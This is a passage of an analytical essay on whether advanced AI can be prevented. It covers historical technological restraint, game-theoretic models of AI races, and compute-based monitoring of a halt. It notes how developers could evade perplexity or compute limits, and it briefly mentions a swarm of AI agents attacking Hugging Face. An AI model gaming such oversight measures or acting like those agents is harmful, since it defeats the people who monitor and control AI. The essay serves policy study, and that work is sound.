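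Several companies are nevertheless testing the ban. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the American startup Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. For about a decade, Congress has used a clause in its spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. A company could wait for Congress to drop the clause or go abroad. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months.

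Three scientific societies want a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, a call they repeated in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Many scientists object more to the timing of such editing than to its aim. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a 2018 summit, who thought the risks too great for trials but wanted to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. So this looks more like a delay than a permanent refusal. The ban has failed once, when He Jiankui created gene-edited twins. The world knows about them partly because he chose to publicise them, so a more discreet scientist might have escaped notice.

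### Biological weapons

Demand for biological weapons came mainly from armed forces. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The great powers lost little by giving them up, because germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the side that releases them. Countries with nuclear weapons also had a stronger deterrent already.

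The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The convention had no inspectors, and even inspectors would have struggled to detect violations, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory.

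The convention therefore limited open possession and use but did not prevent development. No state now admits to having biological weapons, which is a real change from the 1960s. But a superpower was able to break the ban for nearly two decades, so it is a poor model for stopping a technology that only one developer would have to build.

### Nuclear weapons

Many states have held back from nuclear weapons despite the advantage they offer. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, 2022), a study of technological restraint, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that most were abandoned. South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs.

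Some states went without nuclear weapons because an ally protected them. Others feared the cost, diplomatic isolation or a neighbour's response. Public protest probably mattered less. The forum post *Efficacy of AI activism* puts the influence of protest on Sweden's decision to stay non-nuclear at 1% to 15%, which can only be a rough guess. The difficulty of hiding a weapons programme also helped, since bomb-makers need large plants to produce uranium or plutonium, and instruments can detect a test explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Even so, Iraq hid much of its programme from international inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

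Barnett and colleagues argue that people can't forgo technologies with overwhelming advantages, and they treat nuclear weapons as the true test of this view. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues to keep their results from Germany, but the United States had the bomb by 1945. Restraint failed to prevent the invention but then limited its spread surprisingly well. The failure matters more for premise 1, while the later success bears on what would follow if advanced AI were inevitable, because a world in which two states have it may be very different from one in which fifty do.

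### Nuclear power

Electricity companies wanted nuclear power, and so did governments that hoped to import less fuel. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that countries which resisted nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year as a result. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last in 2023. France built far more reactors than either country.

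Regulation and public opposition held back nuclear power in the United States without a ban. According to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, safety regulation made American nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs gave customers another reason to choose other energy sources.

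Coal and gas were available throughout, so no country had to go without electricity to restrict nuclear power. Breaches were also easy to detect, because nobody can build a power station in secret. The restrictions show that a society can turn down billions of dollars a year for decades, but they only limited the technology's use. Engineers had already invented the reactor, and many countries went on using it.

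### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence showed it could be safe, and thought the ability to make such cells was at least a decade away.

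Very few people lose anything if mirror bacteria are never made. Mirror molecules may work as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. A small laboratory working in secret might be hard to find, though it would first need to do a great deal of specialised chemistry. It is too early to say whether the call not to make mirror bacteria will prevent them or only delay them.

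The timing was unusually good. Usually, the medical ethicist Boy Vijlbrief told Undark, people have plenty of room to govern a new technology but don't know enough to do it well, and by the time they understand it, it may be too entrenched to change. Biologists also acted early in the 1970s, when they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Garrison Lovely's essay in The Guardian rightly cites this as a case of restraint, but the pause was short, and the scientists resumed work after agreeing on safety rules.

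### Longer lists

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have slowed, including genetically modified food, fracking and new recreational drugs. For example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many assume.

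AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. It looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Dropping an invention only because it doesn't work doesn't count. The project has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

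Geoengineering is the example with the most money at stake. Planes could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that by mid-century this would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. No large country has done it, partly because scientists and environmental groups have opposed the research that might show whether it is safe. But a taboo among scientists can weaken quickly. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to Korzekwa.

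The vaccine trials suggest how a restraint can last even when it does harm. Infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, yet the first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa's explanation is that officials take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good. They also don't collect the profits. These incentives are a strong restraint, though they can also block useful medicine.

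Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier may be worth a trillion dollars to the world but much less to the company that sells it. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the power company can't charge for it. AI Impacts estimates that a single large country would gain tens of billions of dollars a year or more from geoengineering. That still exceeds the estimated cost, but it is a much weaker incentive than the worldwide gain would be.

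### The technologies nobody remembers

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Some are weapons, such as Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Others are civilian, such as OGAS, an early Soviet "internet" that a government committee cancelled. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

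Few readers will have heard of these examples, and Maas thinks this distorts our view of history. Weapons that nobody builds leave little or no record, so museums and news reports mostly show the ones that were built. Suppose governments considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians remembered all 60 but only 10 of the abandoned ones, restraint would seem to have happened in one case out of seven rather than two out of five. People may also leave out an abandoned technology because they assume it could never have worked.

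Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. A secret programme can pass for restraint until someone exposes it, as the Soviet germ factories did for years. Anyone who looks only for restraint will also find plenty of cases, but these can't show how common restraint is, just as a list of simultaneous inventions can't show how common those are. And some of Maas's cases may not belong. He attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The selection effect is a good reason to distrust the impression that people always build what they can, but it doesn't show how often they hold back.

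### Too recent, or too weakly rewarded?

Barnett and colleagues give little weight to nuclear power and cloning as examples of restraint. They argue that nuclear power had substitutes, and that cloning is recent and its benefits would come slowly. Drago calls their position unfalsifiable, but one can at least check whether societies are less likely to hold back a technology when its benefits are larger.

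| Technology | Reward for whoever goes ahead | Main substitute | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment, adoption | No known case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small for disease, uncertain for enhancement | Embryo testing | Delay, with one known offender |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful in battle | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Little use, but secret production |
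| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some states | Nine states have them |
| Nuclear power | Large, within years | Coal and gas | Limited use |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Mirror molecules from chemists | Nobody can make them yet |

These cases mostly support Barnett and colleagues' view. The unbuilt technologies in the table offered little to whoever might have built them. Geoengineering is a partial exception, but its benefits would be spread across the world and come mostly in the future. In none of these cases did the whole world pass up a technology that would have given its first owner a quick and overwhelming advantage.

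Dozens of states considered having nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons in history, and most decided against it. An ally's protection doesn't explain every case, since Sweden was neutral and South Africa had no nuclear ally. So the prospect of a huge military advantage doesn't compel every state that could have it, although it was enough to produce the first bomb.

The claim that cloning is too recent is reasonable for now, but it would be much less so if cloning became cheap and safe and nobody had used it by 2100. Nuclear power is not recent, and some countries have resisted it for decades. Grace adds that large rewards don't always bring quick results, even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a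 year. This is good evidence that incentives can take a long time to work, but since people did develop penicillin, it is no evidence that incentives can be resisted forever.

There are also very few technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, and hardly any that people seriously tried to stop before they existed. That sample is too small to support much confidence that such technologies always arrive, or that people can stop them.

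### How advanced AI compares

AI lacks most of the features that made restraint easy in the past. Maas lists several: a long path to the finished technology with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds these weaker or absent for AI. An unfinished nuclear bomb is worth nothing, but a chatbot that falls well short of human ability can still earn billions. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Companies can also keep much of what AI earns, whereas the benefits of cleaner air or a cooler planet go mostly to others.

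It is also late to establish a taboo against AI. Opposition to geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but Korzekwa doubts that the same approach would work in AI, where many people have already built their careers. Rules would also be harder to write for AI than for nuclear power, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine, while a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise.

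The standard of success may also have to be higher for AI. A country that builds half as many nuclear power stations removes roughly half the danger. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a policy that stopped nine projects out of ten would still fail. The effort to limit nuclear weapons would not have met that standard.

Some features of AI favour restraint. The most capable systems still depend on large facilities, as nuclear weapons did, so they are harder to develop in secret. Limits on use might also slow development, as they did for nuclear power, because sales help pay for the next system. Korzekwa is unsure how much such limits would help, since a laboratory may be able to make dangerous progress without selling much to the public.

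The most important similarity may be that advanced AI, like biological weapons and mirror bacteria, could harm the people who make it. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy the world, including its owners, it isn't a valuable technology and there is no economic incentive to build it. But the danger deters only people who believe in it. The biologists who warned about mirror life largely agreed about the danger and had little money at stake, whereas AI developers disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and profit from each step towards it.

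## Can rivals stop together if none can stop alone?

A single company or state may well be unable to prevent advanced AI, because its rivals would carry on. But companies and states may be able to prevent it by stopping together. To show that nobody can prevent advanced AI, the argument also needs the premise that they can't or won't do so.

Rivals might fail to stop together for two reasons. Each might prefer to race even if all the others stopped, in which case each would have a reason to cheat on any agreement. Or each might prefer a joint halt but race for fear that the others will. The fear is easier to address, because reliable information about what the others are doing would reduce it.

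### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or stop. Each values getting it first at 10 points, getting it second at 2, and a world in which both stop at 7. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first, so racing is worth 6 on average. The numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. If superintelligence is certain to be safe, one state's payoffs are as follows.

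| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 7 | 2 |
| **Race** | 10 | 6 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a state 10 instead of 7 if its rival stops, and 6 instead of 2 if its rival races, so racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 6, although both would get 7 if they stopped together. A treaty wouldn't help much, because each side would gain by breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

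Now suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, whoever builds it. This halves the expected value of every outcome in which somebody races.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 7 | 1 |
| **Race** | 5 | 3 |

In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each state does better to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Either both states stop or both race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it resembles this game more than a prisoner's dilemma.

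### Beliefs that change the game

With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when a government puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%. A state that races alone gets 10 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. At a 30% chance of catastrophe, that comes to 7 points, the same as for a joint halt.

The threshold also depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy. If a government valued that position at 70 points instead of 10, it would still want to race alone unless it put the danger above 90%. A government would also keep racing if it thought only its rival's AI would be dangerous.

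Rivals can stop together only if all of them are worried, because a single unconvinced government can spoil a halt that everyone else wants. Suppose one of two governments puts the danger at 50% and the other at 10%. The less worried one expects 9 points from racing alone, so it races, and the more worried one then does better by racing too.

Even when both states are worried, whether each does better by stopping depends on how likely it thinks the other is to stop. At 50% danger, stopping is better only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to stop. At 35% danger it needs to be about 84% sure, but at 80% only about 14% sure, so greater danger can partly make up for a lack of trust. This is a problem for Vinge's view that progress would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because terrified governments would be in an assurance game, where a ban is stable once each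 expects the others to observe it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race whose dangers may outweigh the benefits of winning it. Suppose haste raised the danger from 50% when one state races to 90% when both do. Joining the race would then be worth 0.6 points and staying out would be worth 1. Each state would do best to stop regardless of what its rival did, but no government with a leading AI industry acts as if it believes this.

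*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players in simulated AI races found cooperation a major challenge, especially between regulators, because advanced AI could bring so much money, power and control. Players acting as the US government tended to concentrate on competition with China, while those acting as laboratories concentrated on speed. The players had nothing real to lose, so their choices are weak evidence about what frightened governments would do. But the simulations suggest that people easily start treating AI as a race.

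### How careful are teams that race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions rivals would take if none of them stopped. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

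A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter *μ* is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a danger of *ε* to the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

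*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
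|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals makes these races more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

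Every team in this model races, so the model doesn't show whether rivals would agree to stop. It does give a reason to expect a crowded race to be more dangerous than a single project, which makes a joint halt more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams and building trust, which would make the outcome safer even if nobody stopped. Their finding that teams can increase the danger by learning about each other's progress is a problem for inspections, which may reveal that progress to rivals. But they concede that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and an agreement to stop needs trust more than a race does.

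### What could inspectors check?

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips if they agreed to.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate hearing in December 2026 at which Elizabeth Warren questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, a customer alleged to have diverted chips to China. Warren asked whether Huang had really "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. If a government that restricts exports to China can't be sure where the chips are, a treaty would need a much better register of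 them.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, which they can't see from outside a data centre. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things for such evaluators to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators could make an agreement between willing companies credible, but they would be little use against a secret government project, because its managers would never let them in.

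Companies could also limit what their models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of information raises the danger, but companies can't agree on a common limit without it.

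Companies could get around a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be useful alongside other measures.

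Rivals may not have much time to negotiate an agreement to stop. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit that would have taken seven years to reach at the old rate would take one year at the new rate.

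### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Many proposals for a halt rely on counting the operations used to train a model, since large training runs need large data centres. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

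Inspectors would find large training runs easier to detect than small ones. In training, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would require a large and conspicuous installation. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations over the same period would need only about 290 chips, which would fit in one room.

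Better algorithms move frontier training from the first kind of facility towards the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 4,800 in one year, 800 in two and 130 in three. A fixed limit on training operations would therefore allow more capable models every year.

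Anthropic has already changed its advice for this reason. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He noted that the higher threshold had failed to cover an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But with progress at sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of it.

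*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Some plans assume that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. That correction is fair, but the models the disclosure does cover are powerful enough to worry about.

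The problem may be less severe than sixfold a year suggests, because many improvements work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A small hidden project would then gain less from published research than a large company does.

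The other reason is that researchers need a great deal of computing power to discover and test new algorithms. The sixfold estimate comes from years when companies were spending as much as they could on research. If governments shut down the largest clusters, researchers would probably find new algorithms more slowly, although hidden projects could still use the ones already published. So computing limits can work for some years, but only if governments lower them regularly and restrict research as well as training.

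### What companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which is good evidence that a leading developer was unwilling to bind itself to stop alone. But in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, the worst outcome for a developer is to stop while its rival races, so the decision is very weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop if everyone else did.

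In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported. OpenAI did this without waiting for its competitors, so competition doesn't force a company to release everything it builds. But OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the sacrifice was limited, and cancelling a product is much easier than giving up the research behind it.

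OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord shows that fierce competitors can accept a common text when a government brings them together, but they were agreeing to police themselves while continuing to develop AI, which is a much smaller concession than stopping.

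Amodei wants AI companies to go further and slow down. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the idea. Karpf distrusts a plan for self-regulation from the head of the company winning the race. That distrust has some basis, because a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions benefits the leader most. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

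However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because Amodei believes that people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a halt even if every rival could be trusted. In terms of the games, Amodei thinks the danger of careful development is too low, and its rewards too high, for a halt to be the best outcome. But Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

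### What governments could do

Companies can stop together more easily than states can, because a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once. A law that stopped every American developer would remove each one's fear of losing ground to the others. Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

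The SAFE AI Act comes closest to slowing development. It would let a federal testing centre impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies use. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

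These bills show that lawmakers can draft a halt, but not that they will pass one. Companies that publicly call for caution may also want something weaker in practice. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a leaked draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. The following month, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

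No government stands above the United States and China, so they would have to enforce any agreement themselves. They have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline and also wants safety talks with China while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. China may be hard to persuade, because the country that is behind gets less from a halt. Suppose a halt by both countries were worth 4 points to China instead of 7. Even with a 50% chance of catastrophe, China would expect 5 points from racing while the United States stopped, so it would race. The United States might have to offer something in return for a halt, such as access to the benefits of existing AI.

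The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, track AI chips, and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. The research restrictions address the main technical weakness of computing limits, but they have a serious drawback, since inspectors would have to watch what researchers study as well as what data centres run. Both governments would also have to think superintelligence dangerous enough to give up the chance of getting it first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended the opposite, a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

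A joint halt therefore looks technically possible for now, but governments seem unlikely to choose one unless they become much more worried. A serious accident could change that quickly. If they did agree to a halt, they would have to keep renewing it while better algorithms made it easier to break.

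## Does a small yearly chance add up to certainty?

Suppose governments did agree to a halt. In any year the agreement might collapse or a hidden project might succeed, and even a small yearly chance of this would add up to a large one over a century. This suggests another argument for premise 1: anything that has a lasting chance of happening each year will eventually happen. The mathematics is correct, but the argument depends on whether the chance lasts.

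### Adding up the years

The hazard, written *h*, is the chance that somebody creates advanced AI in a given year if nobody has done so before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *h*. If the hazard stays the same, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and the chance of getting through *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance of creation within *t* years is therefore

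1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Hazard | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A 2% yearly chance doesn't add up to 100% after 50 years, because each year's 2% applies only if advanced AI hasn't already been created. The total exceeds 98% after 200 years but never reaches 100%. In this model, "certain in the end" means that the total gets as close to 100% as anyone likes if the process runs long enough.

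A yearly hazard of 2% combines the chances that companies keep paying for research, that governments allow it and that it works. If everyone stopped the research for good, the hazard would be zero. So even a constant hazard would show only that advanced AI is inevitable if research continues. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture includes a similar condition.

### Something else may happen first

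The process could also end before anyone creates advanced AI. Humanity might die out, civilisation might collapse and never recover, or governments might adopt a prohibition that lasts. Let *c* be the chance of such an ending in a year without creation, and let *P* be the chance that somebody eventually creates advanced AI. Creation happens this year with probability *h*. If neither creation nor an ending happens, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*), the world starts the next year with the same chance *P* ahead of it. So

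*P* = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)*P*,

which gives

*P* = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*).

With *h* = 2% and *c* = 0.5%, the chance of eventual creation is about 80%. If *c* were also 2%, it would be about 51%. The chance depends almost entirely on the ratio of *h* to *c*. If both original values were ten times smaller, the chance would still be about 80%, but the wait would be about ten times as long.

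The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and some of the possible endings are more welcome than others. People who fear advanced AI might see a prohibition as a success, whereas extinction would prevent advanced AI only by killing everyone who could build it. A prohibition also counts as an ending here only if it lasts forever, which is hard to achieve if better algorithms keep making it easier to break. Many proposals are less ambitious than a permanent ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that experts could soon agree on sufficient conditions for continuing AI development. An agreement that lapsed once such conditions were met would push the hazard close to zero for some years and then let it rise again.

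### A chance that shrinks

The yearly chance may also fall by itself. Suppose it starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 1.8% in the second year and 1.62% in the third. The chance that advanced AI is ever created is then only about 18%, the same as over ten years at a constant 2%.

The general rule concerns the sum of the hazards. The chance that nobody ever creates advanced AI is the product

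(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>)…,

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard in the first year, *h*<sub>2</sub> in the second, and so on. If every hazard is below 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub> + … diverges, meaning that it grows without limit. A constant 2% passes the test, since its sum reaches 1 after 50 years, 2 after 100 and so on. The hazard that shrinks by a tenth each year fails it, because its sum never exceeds 0.2.

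Advanced AI can be certain to be created eventually even if the yearly chance keeps falling, as long as it falls slowly enough. Suppose that, if AI has not been created yet, the chance of creating it in a given year is 2% divided by the number of the year, so 2% in the first year, 1% in the second, about 0.67% in the third, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, which makes creation certain eventually, but it would take hundreds of trillions of years to reach an even chance, so the certainty would have no practical importance.

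The real yearly chance of creating advanced AI could rise or fall. It would fall if a taboo against advanced AI grew stronger, or if the remaining technical problems proved much harder than those already solved. Cheaper chips and better algorithms raise it, and for now their effect seems stronger.

Uncertainty can also make a person's estimate of the hazard fall over time. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that the hazard is a constant 4% and a 50% chance that advanced AI is impossible, which would make the hazard zero. They would put the chance of creating it at 2% for the coming year, but only 50% for all time. If 50 years passed without success, they would have good reason to suspect that it was impossible, and their yearly estimate would drop below 0.5%. So someone who gives a 2% chance for next year need not think that advanced AI will come eventually.

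### What a delay is worth

Critics sometimes object that a slowdown would "only delay" advanced AI, but the delay could last decades. If the yearly chance never falls to zero and nothing else ends the process, a policy that cut that chance from 2% to 1% would leave the eventual chance at 100% but double the average wait from 50 years to 100. A 20-year-old with 60 years left to live would have a 45% chance of seeing advanced AI instead of 70%.

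If advanced AI turned out to be a disaster, that difference would matter a great deal to the 20-year-old. A delay would also give people time to prepare, but someone with a disease that advanced AI could cure might die waiting. These benefits and harms depend on what advanced AI would do, and they remain even if it eventually arrives.

A delay can also change whether advanced AI is ever created, if something else might end the process first. With *c* = 0.5%, cutting the hazard from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of eventual creation from 80% to 67%. That is good news for those who fear advanced AI if the process is likely to be ended by a lasting prohibition, but not if it is likely to be ended by a nuclear war.

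### What forecasts suggest about the hazard

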